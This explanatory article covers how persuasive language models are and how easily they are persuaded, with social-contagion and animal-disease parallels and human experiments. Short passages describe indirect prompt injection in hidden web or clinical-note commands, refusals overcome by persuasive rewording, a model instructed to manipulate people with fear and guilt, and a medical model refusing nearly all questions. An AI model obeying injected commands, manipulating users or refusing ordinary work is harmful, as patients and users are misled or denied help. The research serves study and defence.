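# Persuasive reach and susceptibility to persuasion in language models

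## What it means for a language model to persuade and to be persuaded

Persuasive reach and susceptibility to persuasion are two properties of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Persuasive reach is the total change that a model's messages cause in what people or other models believe and choose. Susceptibility is the average difference between a model's answers or actions after it receives a message and what they would have been without that message. The distinction comes from research on how behaviours spread through human social networks, and several groups now apply it to language models.

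Language models' ability to persuade and their susceptibility to persuasion already matter in practice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes studies in which AI was better than elite debaters at shifting people's attitudes in written conversation. Models are also easy to mislead in some settings. When researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, inserted one false recommendation into real hospital notes, many models accepted it as sound medical advice.

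### Models, agents and chatbots

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its developer trains it to do this on text, often hundreds of billions of words, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Further training teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. After training, the internal numbers normally stay fixed.

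A prompt is the text someone gives the model to respond to. The context is everything the model has available while it writes, including the prompt, the developer's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, and any files or search results. After training, an argument can influence a model only through the context. Its effect ends with the conversation unless the software saves notes and loads them into a later one.

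A user-facing chatbot is a model with a chat window and standing instructions from the company that runs it. An agent is a model that can use software to act, for instance to search the web, open files or send messages, over many steps until it finishes a task. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass their output to one another: one might read patient records, another draft a letter, and another check the draft. Each agent's output becomes part of another's context, so the same model can be a persuader (the party whose message could change another's belief or choice) and a moment later a persuadee (the party that receives such a message). In their essay *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (2026), Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues warn that a persuasive model in such a chain could spread misinformation to a more susceptible one with no human to catch it.

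### Persuasion and its neighbours

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe defines persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence another's mental state through communication, while the other keeps freedom of choice. In *Must Read*, a survey of more than 150 articles, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) call this definition widely adopted. The terms "intentional" and "mental state" fit language models badly. Philosophers disagree about whether a model has intentions or mental states, and a hospital note can mislead a model even if its author didn't intend to.

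*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines persuasion as influencing an agent by appealing to its cognitive or decision-making processes, in a way that it can in principle resist. The last condition excludes coercion, where a threat leaves the agent no real choice.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) treats manipulation as a form of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the other party's ability to decide. Deception is manipulation that works by creating a false belief. Someone can also manipulate without deceiving, for example by playing on guilt.

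Rational persuasion and manipulation are easier to distinguish in theory than in conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. An honest method can also lead to a bad result. For example, a person may follow excellent advice and give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. How a message persuades is therefore separate from whether it does harm, and neither can be determined by measuring belief change alone.

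Trying to manipulate people also differs from succeeding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, others talked with a model that had only the hidden goal, and a comparison group read one-sided information cards. In the experiments on public policy, 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, against 8.8% for the model with only a goal. Both models changed people's views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two models.

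Following an instruction is also different from being persuaded. If a user asks for a leaflet claiming that milk cures ulcers and the model writes one, the user has changed the model's output but not its answer to the question "does milk cure ulcers?" *When helpfulness backfires* treats this as a separate hazard, in which a model too inclined to be helpful complies with requests that produce false medical information. Agents have a related weakness to indirect prompt injection, which *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes. Someone hides commands in a web page or clinical note, and the model acts on them when it retrieves the text. A hidden command to recommend a drug is an instruction, unlike a statement that the drug works, which the model can accept or reject as a claim.

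Requests can also involve persuasion, when argument changes how the model responds. Bozdag and colleagues cite experiments in which models refused a plain request for help with something illegal but often answered after the experimenter reworded it persuasively. Persuasion explains the difference between the model's responses to the two versions.

### From a hospital note to a patient

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant to turn discharge notes into plain summaries for patients. One note tells a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, which is false and unsafe advice. The assistant treats it as ordinary guidance and includes it in the summary, and the patient follows it.

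Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the press release for a study in The Lancet Digital Health, reports that several models did accept the false advice about milk instead of flagging it. The researchers also tested the models on health myths from Reddit and short clinical scenarios written by physicians. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the models accepted about 32% of the fabricated claims overall, almost 47% of those in hospital notes and 9% of those from Reddit.

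When the assistant reads the note, whoever wrote the false sentence is the persuader and the assistant is the persuadee. The assistant's susceptibility is how far the note shifts its answer. Because the claim is false, this is harmful susceptibility. If the note had contained a correct new test result, the same shift would have been justified updating, a desirable change of belief in response to good evidence. The 47% is not quite a measure of susceptibility, since it counts how often models accepted a claim. A researcher would still have to subtract how often the same models endorse the claim when no note contains it.

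When the patient reads the summary, the assistant becomes the persuader. That reading is one exposure, a single occasion on which a persuadee receives a persuader's message. Persuasiveness is the average change that a persuader causes per exposure, again compared with what would have happened without the message. The Mount Sinai study had no patients, so it did not measure persuasiveness.

Patients do not necessarily believe whatever a fluent assistant writes. Akbulut and colleagues tested something close to this in their health experiments, where participants rated their preference between two invented food supplements before and after a chat with a model or a set of cards. The model instructed to manipulate reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did, but the model given only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. The groups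 did not differ significantly in how many participants gave up bonus money for a trial of the supplement or agreed to see a health adviser.

After reading the note, the assistant has to mention the claim before it can persuade the patient of it. It might accept the advice but leave it out of a short summary, or quote the advice while warning against it. Neither trait covers this choice, which determines whether the patient encounters the claim at all.

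### What counts as a model's belief

Experiments cannot settle whether the assistant "believed" the note. Jones and Bergen describe the dispute. Some philosophers hold that language models have the right kind of causal link to the world to have beliefs about it, while others hold that models learn only patterns in the form of language. Research on persuasion can proceed without resolving this dispute if it uses a working definition of a model's belief as what the model states or does under test.

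*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) uses a minimal definition of persuasion. Persuadee B answers a question with *y*<sub>B</sub>, and persuader A argues for its own answer, *y*<sub>A</sub>. B then answers again, and the attempt succeeds if the new answer equals *y*<sub>A</sub>. The persuasion rate is the share of successes across many questions. Other researchers measure agreement on a scale or look for a change in behavior, such as a model abandoning a safety rule it had followed earlier.

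Statements and actions can differ, in people as in models, so a careful test records both where it can. Refusals can also make test results misleading. In the Mount Sinai study, the medical model MediPhi accepted 0% of the false claims, but Dennstädt explains in *Medical False Statements* that it refused to answer almost everything. Refusals affect measures of persuasiveness too. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) counted a refusal to argue as an attempt with no effect, and concluded that persuasion scores mix a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to do so. A model that declines everything can therefore appear hard to persuade and bad at persuading, even though the test has revealed little about either trait.

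### The four combinations

If the traits are separate, a model can be high or low on each. Both traits vary by degree, and "high" and "low" are relative to other models.

| | Low susceptibility | High susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| **High persuasiveness** | Convinces others of its own errors and is hard to correct | Takes in a false claim and convinces others of it |
| **Low persuasiveness** | Ignores good corrections and has little effect even when it is right | Acts on false input itself but convinces few others |

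Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had models argue with one another over several turns and found examples for part of this table. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B were about equally persuasive, and both did 30% better than Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. But GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama. OpenAI's o4-mini was both persuasive and resistant. All four models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are little guide to the level of either trait in current systems, but they show that models with similar persuasiveness can differ widely in susceptibility.

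A persuasive model that resists persuasion is probably desirable as a tutor or a health adviser, so long as it starts out right. If it starts out wrong, its users are likely to change their minds before it does. Bozdag and colleagues make a similar point in their essay, which describes a model that never updates as brittle and unhelpful.

A model that is easily persuaded but has little persuasive power does harm through its actions. A customer-service agent that can be talked into an undeserved refund loses the company money even if it never convinces anyone. When a model is both easily persuaded and persuasive, the harm can spread further, because anyone who gets a false claim into its context also gets a persuasive model arguing for that claim. In a multi-agent system, the next reader may be another model that is both persuasive and easily persuaded.

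### Persuasiveness and reach

A model's reach depends on its persuasiveness and on the number and kind of exposures. A model that changes the mind of one reader in a hundred and has a million readers changes ten thousand minds. It has far more reach than a far more persuasive model that wins over half of its hundred readers and so changes only fifty. Exposure depends largely on factors outside the model, such as how many people use the product, what they ask it, and whether the company places it in a search engine. Jones and Bergen list the speed and low cost of machine-written text as a source of influence independent of its quality, and they cite psychological research suggesting that repetition alone can make a claim more believable.

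Spreading a claim may take little skill. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two unreviewed papers about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. They stated outright in one of the papers that its contents were made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing the disease as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

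The chatbots did not push the idea hard. Osmanovic Thunström recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbot named the disease after going through likelier explanations. But the potential audience was large. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. Other researchers were also taken in and cited one of the fake papers in a peer-reviewed journal, which Osmanovic Thunström thinks made the disease look more real to the chatbots. The case shows that the models picked up the claim and repeated it to users, but it doesn't measure reach, which would require knowing how many users believed in the disease because of what a chatbot told them.

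### Two open questions

Researchers cannot estimate persuasiveness and susceptibility separately from just one conversation. When one model talks another into a false answer, the first may be especially persuasive, the second may be easily persuaded, or the result may be peculiar to that pair.

Estimates of susceptibility and persuasiveness may not predict how a model behaves in use. The models in the Mount Sinai study accepted false claims from hospital notes about five times as often as those from Reddit, so a susceptibility score based on one kind of source could badly mislead a buyer who plans to use the model on another. Persuasiveness scores may be no more consistent. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models, seven different models ranked first on at least one test.

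## How social contagion research separates influence from susceptibility

The same ambiguity arises when one person takes up a product soon after a friend does. Researchers in sociology and marketing argued about whether influential people or easily influenced people matter more long before the question came up for language models. A randomized experiment on Facebook later let them estimate the two traits separately. Geneticists who study disease in farm animals use very similar mathematics.

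### Influential people or easily influenced people

In the 1940s and 1950s, the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz argued that the mass media reach most people indirectly, through a small minority of "opinion leaders" who pass views on to people they know. Many later marketing studies assumed that such people can speed up or block a product's adoption. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) call this the influentials hypothesis and use computer simulations to work out when it would be true.

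Watts and Dodds simulated a population of 10,000 people, each with influence over a few others picked at random. Everyone began with option A and switched to option B once a large enough share of the people who influenced them had switched. Watts and Dodds switched one person to B, counted how many others followed, and repeated this many times with new populations. They defined influential people as the 10% with influence over the most others.

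Large cascades required a critical mass of people who would switch after a single contact did, and who were linked closely enough to trigger one another. When that critical mass existed, almost anyone could start a large cascade. When the average person influenced three others, an influential person influenced about six but triggered cascades barely larger than average. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends more on wind, heat and dry fuel than on the spark. In a far more unequal network, influential people triggered cascades over ten times the average size, but only when conditions barely allowed cascades.

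Watts and Dodds had little data on real influence networks, so they had to assume a network structure. They also defined influence as the number of people someone can sway, which is closer to reach than to persuasiveness. Their choice of rule determined whether influential people were easy to influence. Under the rule just described, someone who influences many people is also influenced by many, so a single contact who switches is a small share of the total and rarely makes them switch too. Watts and Dodds also tried a rule borrowed from epidemics, in which every contact is a separate chance of transmission. That made well-connected people easier to influence, but they were only modestly better than average at starting cascades. Simulation alone could not establish which rule fits real people, or whether influential people are also more susceptible in reality.

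### Why observation cannot settle the dispute

Observing whose friends copy them in a real network is not enough to show who is influential. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain why using the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Suppose Ian jumps after his friend Joey. Joey may have inspired him. Or they may have become friends because they both like roller coasters, and the same love of thrills may have led them both to jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge in the first case, but not in the other two.

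Homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, can be mistaken for contagion. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured. Their injuries also affect their weight, so an observer who didn't know about the injuries might conclude that weight gain is contagious. Shared surroundings can mislead in the same way, for instance if a fast-food restaurant opens near both students. Friends also influence each other at the same time, which makes it hard to tell who influenced whom.

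Shalizi and Thomas prove that if friends share an unmeasured trait that affects their behavior, observational data cannot separate the trait's effect from the friends' influence on each other without strong extra assumptions. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends partly because they both love thrills. Joey's past behavior is then evidence of how much Ian loves thrills, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's behavior therefore helps predict Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him. Adjusting for measured traits solves the problem only if those traits capture everything relevant about the hidden one.

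Aral, Sundararajan and Muchnik (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, studied the spread of a mobile service among 27.4 million users of a messaging network. They matched users whose friends had adopted the service with similar users whose friends had not. They estimated that earlier methods had overstated influence by 300–700% and that homophily explained more than half of the apparent contagion. Shalizi and Thomas point out that matching controls only for recorded traits, so even the corrected estimate may include some homophily.

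Language models present a similar difficulty because two models trained on much the same text may give the same answer even if neither influenced the other.

### The Facebook experiment

Aral and Walker (2012), in *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks*, dealt with these problems by randomizing who received messages. They used a commercial Facebook application for sharing opinions about films. When a user rated a film, for example, the application automatically notified a random selection of that user's friends and told them how to install it. Over 44 days, 7,730 users sent 41,686 of these notifications among their 1.3 million friends, 976 of whom adopted the application.

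Each user was a persuader, each friend a potential persuadee, and each notification an exposure. Because recipients were chosen at random, friends who received notifications and friends who did not were alike on average in their tastes and surroundings, including in ways nobody had recorded. Aral and Walker could therefore attribute differences in adoption to the notifications. Random selection also prevented users from notifying only the friends most likely to welcome a message.

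All the notifications carried the same kind of standard information, so a sender's skill with words did not affect the results. Influence, as Aral and Walker use the term, is therefore a narrow kind of persuasiveness, the effect of receiving a fixed message from one sort of person instead of another. A language model's persuasiveness depends heavily on what it writes, which this experiment deliberately held constant.

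### The hazard model

Some friends would have installed the application without any notification. Aral and Walker call this spontaneous adoption, and they estimated it alongside influence and susceptibility using a hazard model, a standard tool for studying how long it takes for something to happen. The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so at a given moment. For a persuader *i* and a persuadee *j*, the hazard is:

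λ<sub>j</sub>(t) = λ<sub>0</sub>(t) × exp[ N<sub>j</sub>(t)β<sub>N</sub> + X<sub>i</sub>β<sub>spont,i</sub> + X<sub>j</sub>β<sub>spont,j</sub> + N<sub>j</sub>(t)X<sub>i</sub>β<sub>infl</sub> + N<sub>j</sub>(t)X<sub>j</sub>β<sub>susc</sub> ]

Here N<sub>j</sub>(t) is the number of notifications that *j* has received from *i* by time *t*. X<sub>i</sub> and X<sub>j</sub> are the two people's attributes, such as age, sex and relationship status, and the researchers estimate each β from the data.

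| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| λ<sub>0</sub>(t) | The baseline rate of adoption at time *t* |
| N<sub>j</sub>(t)β<sub>N</sub> | The effect of notifications, holding both people's attributes constant |
| X<sub>i</sub>β<sub>spont,i</sub> | How readily friends of people like *i* adopt with no notification |
| X<sub>j</sub>β<sub>spont,j</sub> | How readily people like *j* adopt with no notification |
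| N<sub>j</sub>(t)X<sub>i</sub>β<sub>infl</sub> | Influence: how *i*'s attributes change the effect of a notification |
| N<sub>j</sub>(t)X<sub>j</sub>β<sub>susc</sub> | Susceptibility: how *j*'s attributes change the effect of a notification |

If *j* has received no notifications, N<sub>j</sub>(t) is zero and only the terms for spontaneous adoption remain. These terms include the persuader's attributes to account for homophily, since film lovers tend to have friends who also love films and might install the application without a notification.

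A notification multiplies the rate of adoption by exp(β<sub>N</sub> + X<sub>i</sub>β<sub>infl</sub> + X<sub>j</sub>β<sub>susc</sub>), the product of separate factors for the notification, the persuader and the persuadee. As a hypothetical example, if a notification doubles the rate at baseline, the persuader's attributes multiply this by 1.5, and the persuadee's multiply it by 0.8, then one notification raises the rate to 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 times its spontaneous level.

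Without the terms for spontaneous adoption, a group that likes the product could look easily influenced. Women in the experiment were likely to adopt spontaneously but were 12% less susceptible to influence than men. A researcher who counted only installations after a notification could have concluded that women were more susceptible than men.

### What Aral and Walker found

People over 31 were 51% more influential than people under 18 and were the least susceptible age group. Men were 49% more influential than women. Married people were 140% more influential than people who described themselves as in a relationship, and engaged people were 53% more susceptible than single people. These percentages are relative differences in adoption rates, which were low throughout, so even a large difference meant few extra installations.

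Aral and Walker then used the estimates to score 12 million Facebook users, with 85 million relationships among them, on influence and susceptibility. People who scored high on one trait tended to score low on the other, and almost no one scored high on both. The friends of influential people were about as susceptible as everyone else's, so influence did not come just from having easily influenced friends. High influence scores were more common than high susceptibility scores. Influential people also tended to be connected to one another, while highly susceptible people did not cluster. Both traits contributed to the spread of the application, which partly supported each side of the old dispute.

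Aral and Walker calculated influence and susceptibility scores for 12 million people from the attributes in their profiles, not from how each person behaved as a persuader or persuadee. The influence score of a 35-year-old single woman combines the estimated effects of being over 31, single and female, so another woman with the same profile gets the same score even if her friends trust her judgment of films far more. The finding that almost no one is high on both traits therefore describes combinations of demographic attributes, and it does not show whether an individual can be both very influential and very susceptible. If high scores were rare, few people would score high on both even if the traits were unrelated. For example, if one person in 20 were high on each of two unrelated traits, only one in 400 would be high on both.

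The experiment also involved only one product. Aral and Walker write that it is still unclear whether influence and susceptibility are general characteristics of people or depend on what is spreading.

In *Predicting peer-to-peer and collective social contagion from individual behaviour*, Zhou, Lü and colleagues (2021) estimated each user's influence and susceptibility from records of who reshared whose posts on Twitter and Weibo, a similar Chinese service. They assumed that the probability of one user resharing another's post is the poster's influence multiplied by the resharer's susceptibility. A user gets a high influence score if people who rarely reshare anything often reshare that user's posts. Each person's score depends on other people's scores, so the algorithm starts everyone at the same value and recalculates until the scores stabilize.

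In all four of their datasets, Zhou and colleagues again found almost no one who was high in both influence and susceptibility. But the correlation between the two traits across individuals was weak and varied from one dataset to another, so their results give little support to a general trade-off. Influential people clustered together in only some of the datasets. Nobody randomized who saw which posts, so homophily may have affected the scores. People with the same tastes are likely to reshare more of each other's posts, regardless of who is influential.

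### The parallel in livestock disease

Geneticists who want to breed healthier animals face much the same problem. Whether a cow catches a disease depends on its own susceptibility and on the infectivity of its infected companions, meaning their ability to pass the disease on. Lipschutz-Powell, Woolliams and Doeschl-Wilson (2014), in *A unifying theory for genetic epidemiological analysis of binary disease data*, derived the probability that an initially healthy animal *j* has become infected by time *t*:

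P<sub>j</sub>(t) = 1 − exp(−Λ<sub>j</sub>(t)), where Λ<sub>j</sub>(t) = g<sub>j</sub> × Σ<sub>k</sub> c<sub>jk</sub> f<sub>k</sub> D<sub>k</sub>(t)

The symbol g<sub>j</sub> stands for the animal's susceptibility. For every other animal *k*, c<sub>jk</sub> is how often the two meet, f<sub>k</sub> is *k*'s infectivity, and D<sub>k</sub>(t) is how long *k* has been infectious. The animal's risk depends on its susceptibility multiplied by the summed infectivity of its infected contacts, weighted by the amount of contact. In persuasion, f<sub>k</sub> corresponds to persuasiveness, and the frequency and duration of contact correspond to the number of exposures.

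The exponential keeps the probability below 1. When Λ is 0.1, the probability of infection is about 10%, and doubling Λ raises it to 18%. But doubling Λ from 2 to 4 raises the probability only from 86% to 98%. So when nearly every animal catches the disease, it is hard to tell a highly infectious animal from an ordinary one. Likewise, a persuasion experiment can't show which persuader is stronger if nearly every persuadee gives in.

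Tsairidou, Anacleto and colleagues (2019) explain in *Enhancing genetic disease control by selecting for lower host infectivity and susceptibility* that infectivity can't be observed directly. It can only be inferred from whether other animals become infected, which also depends on how susceptible those animals are. The paper defines susceptibility as the tendency to catch the disease from an animal of average infectivity, and infectivity as the ability to pass it to an animal of average susceptibility.

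Researchers can still infer both susceptibility and infectivity if they observe animals in enough different groups. Anche, Bijma and De Jong (2015), in *Genetic analysis of infectious diseases*, simulated 100 groups of 100 animals with one gene that affected susceptibility and another that affected infectivity. They estimated both genes' effects, with some bias, from the animals' genes and a record of which animals had become infected. The estimates were relative because such data cannot determine the absolute level of either trait. If every animal became twice as infectious and half as susceptible, every risk of infection would stay the same.

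Separating the traits can have practical benefits. Tsairidou and colleagues simulated a breeding program against a disease. Before selection, each infected animal in a fully susceptible herd would pass the disease to 7.64 others on average. Breeders needed seven generations to bring this number below 1, the level below which an epidemic dies out, when they selected only for low susceptibility, but three when they also selected for low infectivity.

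The comparison with disease has limits. In these disease models, an animal catches the disease only from another animal, but a person or a language model can adopt a belief spontaneously. A language model can also argue for a claim that it would reject if asked, whereas an animal must be infected to infect others. Finally, the disease models cannot represent backfire. Their formula only multiplies and adds non-negative quantities, so contact never makes infection less likely.

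### Four conditions for language models

To describe each language model by one number for persuasiveness and another for susceptibility, researchers need four conditions to hold.

Influence and susceptibility may not be stable across partners and topics. Aral and Walker could not establish stability in people because they studied only one product. For language models, the gap between hospital notes and Reddit posts in the Mount Sinai study is a reason to doubt it. Susceptibility could also vary by topic if, for example, a model resists false medical claims but readily accepts false legal ones.

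*Pair effects are small.* Epidemiologists call their version of this assumption separable mixing. Anche and colleagues explain that transmission then depends on one animal's infectivity and the other's susceptibility, not on the particular combination. Among people, pair effects can be very large. In the Facebook experiment, women had 46% more influence over men than over other women. *Tie Strength, Embeddedness, and Social Influence* (Aral and Walker, 2014), a further analysis of the experiment, found that people had 1,355% more influence over friends who had attended the same college and 622% more over friends who lived in the same town. A language model might, for example, find arguments in its own style especially convincing. To detect such effects, researchers need a crossed design, in which every persuader meets every persuadee, and a statistical model that separates pair effects from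 the effects of each party.

*The traits can vary independently.* They may still be correlated. For instance, persuasive models might usually be hard to persuade. A second score would still add information, but only if some models broke this pattern or developers could change one trait without changing the other. The weak correlations that Zhou and colleagues found suggest that the traits can vary independently in people, but the traits have different causes in people than in language models.

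Some evidence from social media suggests that traits measured in pairs can predict spread in groups. Zhou and colleagues predicted later resharing between pairs of users better with both influence and susceptibility than with either alone, and using both also helped them identify the people whose posts spread furthest. But the arrangement of people in a network matters too. In simulations by Aral and Dhillon (2018), standard models that ignored how influence and susceptibility were distributed across the network underestimated spread by 21.7% on average. The best people to start a cascade also overlapped by only 19.8% between these models and those that included the distribution. *The role of susceptible individuals in spreading dynamics* (Su, Zhou and Lü, 2024) reports simulations in which susceptible people mattered especially when celebrities spread the information.

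In experiments with language-model agents, *Contagion Networks* (2026) found that some agents influenced others more than others influenced them. Spread through the group depended on the whole pattern of influence between pairs, which no single pair's result could reveal. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes complex contagion, in which an idea spreads only when several neighbors reinforce it. Measurements from pairs could miss this effect, because a model that never gives in to one persuader might still give in to several.

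## Measuring how persuasive a model is and how far its influence reaches

Unlike the Facebook experiment, which held the message constant, a test of a language model's persuasiveness has to measure the effect of whatever the model writes. For a persuader *i* and a persuadee *j*, the effect of one exposure is:

e<sub>ij</sub> = Y<sub>j</sub>(i) − Y<sub>j</sub>(0)

Y<sub>j</sub>(i) is the persuadee's belief after the message, and Y<sub>j</sub>(0) is what the belief would have been at the same moment without the message. Researchers often measure belief on a scale from 0 to 100 and count movement toward the persuader's position as positive, so a negative effect means the message backfired. A persuader's persuasiveness is the average of e<sub>ij</sub> across persuadees, and a persuadee's susceptibility is the average across persuaders.

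Researchers randomize who receives the message, as Aral and Walker did, and compare the groups' average beliefs, because they can't observe the same person's belief both with and without the message.

### From persuasiveness to reach

Persuasive reach adds up the effects on everyone:

R<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> n<sub>ij</sub> e<sub>ij</sub> + S<sub>i</sub>

Here n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times *j* receives a message from *i*, and e<sub>ij</sub> is now the average effect of those exposures. S<sub>i</sub> is onward spread, the change among people who hear the claim from someone the persuader influenced.

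Suppose one chatbot shifts 10 million people by an average of 1 point, and another shifts 100,000 people by an average of 10 points. If we leave out onward spread, the first has a reach of 10 million person-points and the second has a reach of 1 million. If the number of people who switch sides is proportional to the total shift, the first also causes ten times as many people to switch. That proportion can vary, because an average shift of 1 point could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in a hundred moved from one end of a 100-point scale to the other.

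A chatbot that shifts many people's views slightly is harder to study than one that shifts a few people's views a lot. Measuring a 1-point shift with the same relative precision as a 10-point shift takes about a hundred times as many participants, so a small experiment could easily miss an effect that matters a great deal across a large audience.

In the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin argues that most research focuses on the effect per person and neglects how many people see the content. Pieces of digital content usually differ far more in their number of exposures than in the effect of each exposure.

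A model's total influence can exceed its direct effect, because the people it persuades may persuade others. If every point of change causes another 0.2 points among other people, and those points spread at the same rate, the total is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the direct effect. Persuasion experiments rarely measure this spread. Belief is also an imperfect guide to it, because people keep some of their beliefs to themselves and share some claims they don't believe. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) analyzed three surveys about false claims and found that the correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it ranged from 0.34 to 0.61.

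### A randomized experiment, step by step

The four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* show how researchers estimate persuasiveness using human participants. In the three experiments on political attitudes, each participant first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, in the control group, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. Conversations with persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes, after which participants answered the three questions again.

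The researchers then compared final ratings between groups, adjusting for the initial ratings and the topic. If both groups start at 45, and the persuaded group ends at 58 while the control group ends at 47, the estimated effect is 11 points, not 13, because the control group's ratings rose by 2 points without persuasion. The neutral chat also ensures that the effect comes from the argument and not just from spending 15 minutes in conversation.

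Dropouts can bias a randomized experiment. If people who dislike being argued with leave early, the persuader seems more persuasive than it is. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left after meeting their partner, and in two experiments the rate differed between groups. The researchers recalculated the results under unfavorable assumptions about who had left, and AI was still more persuasive than the human persuaders.

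In a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An estimate of reach therefore needs to include the time since the conversations, because months later they may account for only about a seventh of the change they caused at first.

Measuring belief only before and after a conversation also misses how it changes in between. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after every message from a model. They sorted the results into two groups of similar size. Beliefs moved by about 4 points on average in one group and about 44 in the other, where most of the movement came early in the conversation and was then partly reversed. The overall average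 of 23 points is far from both groups' averages, although the sorting method would have produced separate groups even if people varied smoothly.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design on a much larger scale. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, and varied the models' size, training and instructions.

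Larger models were more persuasive, but differences in training mattered more. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift a person's belief most, and had the persuader send that one. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o.

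Instructions mattered too. Models told to present facts and evidence shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving a model information about the participant, which many people fear will make AI especially persuasive, added only about 0.4 points. A persuasiveness score therefore describes a model together with its instructions and any system that selects its replies, and it may no longer apply if a company changes the instructions.

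The most persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims, and often more false ones. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

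Talking with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted attitudes 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. By the reach formula, a message would still cause more total immediate change if it reached just over one and a half times as many people as the conversation. It probably could, since it takes a minute to read and people outside a paid study may not want a long political discussion with a chatbot. The one-month follow-up covered only conversations with GPT-4o, which kept 36–42% of their effect.

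### Models against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with five groups of human persuaders, who could win prizes for doing well.

| Human persuaders | Preparation or experience | Shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Top tenth in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
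| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 |

AI shifted attitudes by about 13 points. Its lead over human persuaders ranged from 4.1 points for the coached debaters to 8.2 points for members of the public. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

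Much of this lead seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The comparison therefore depends on how exposure is measured. AI was clearly more persuasive per conversation, but the researchers found no clear difference between AI and humans among conversations with the same number of claims.

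The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

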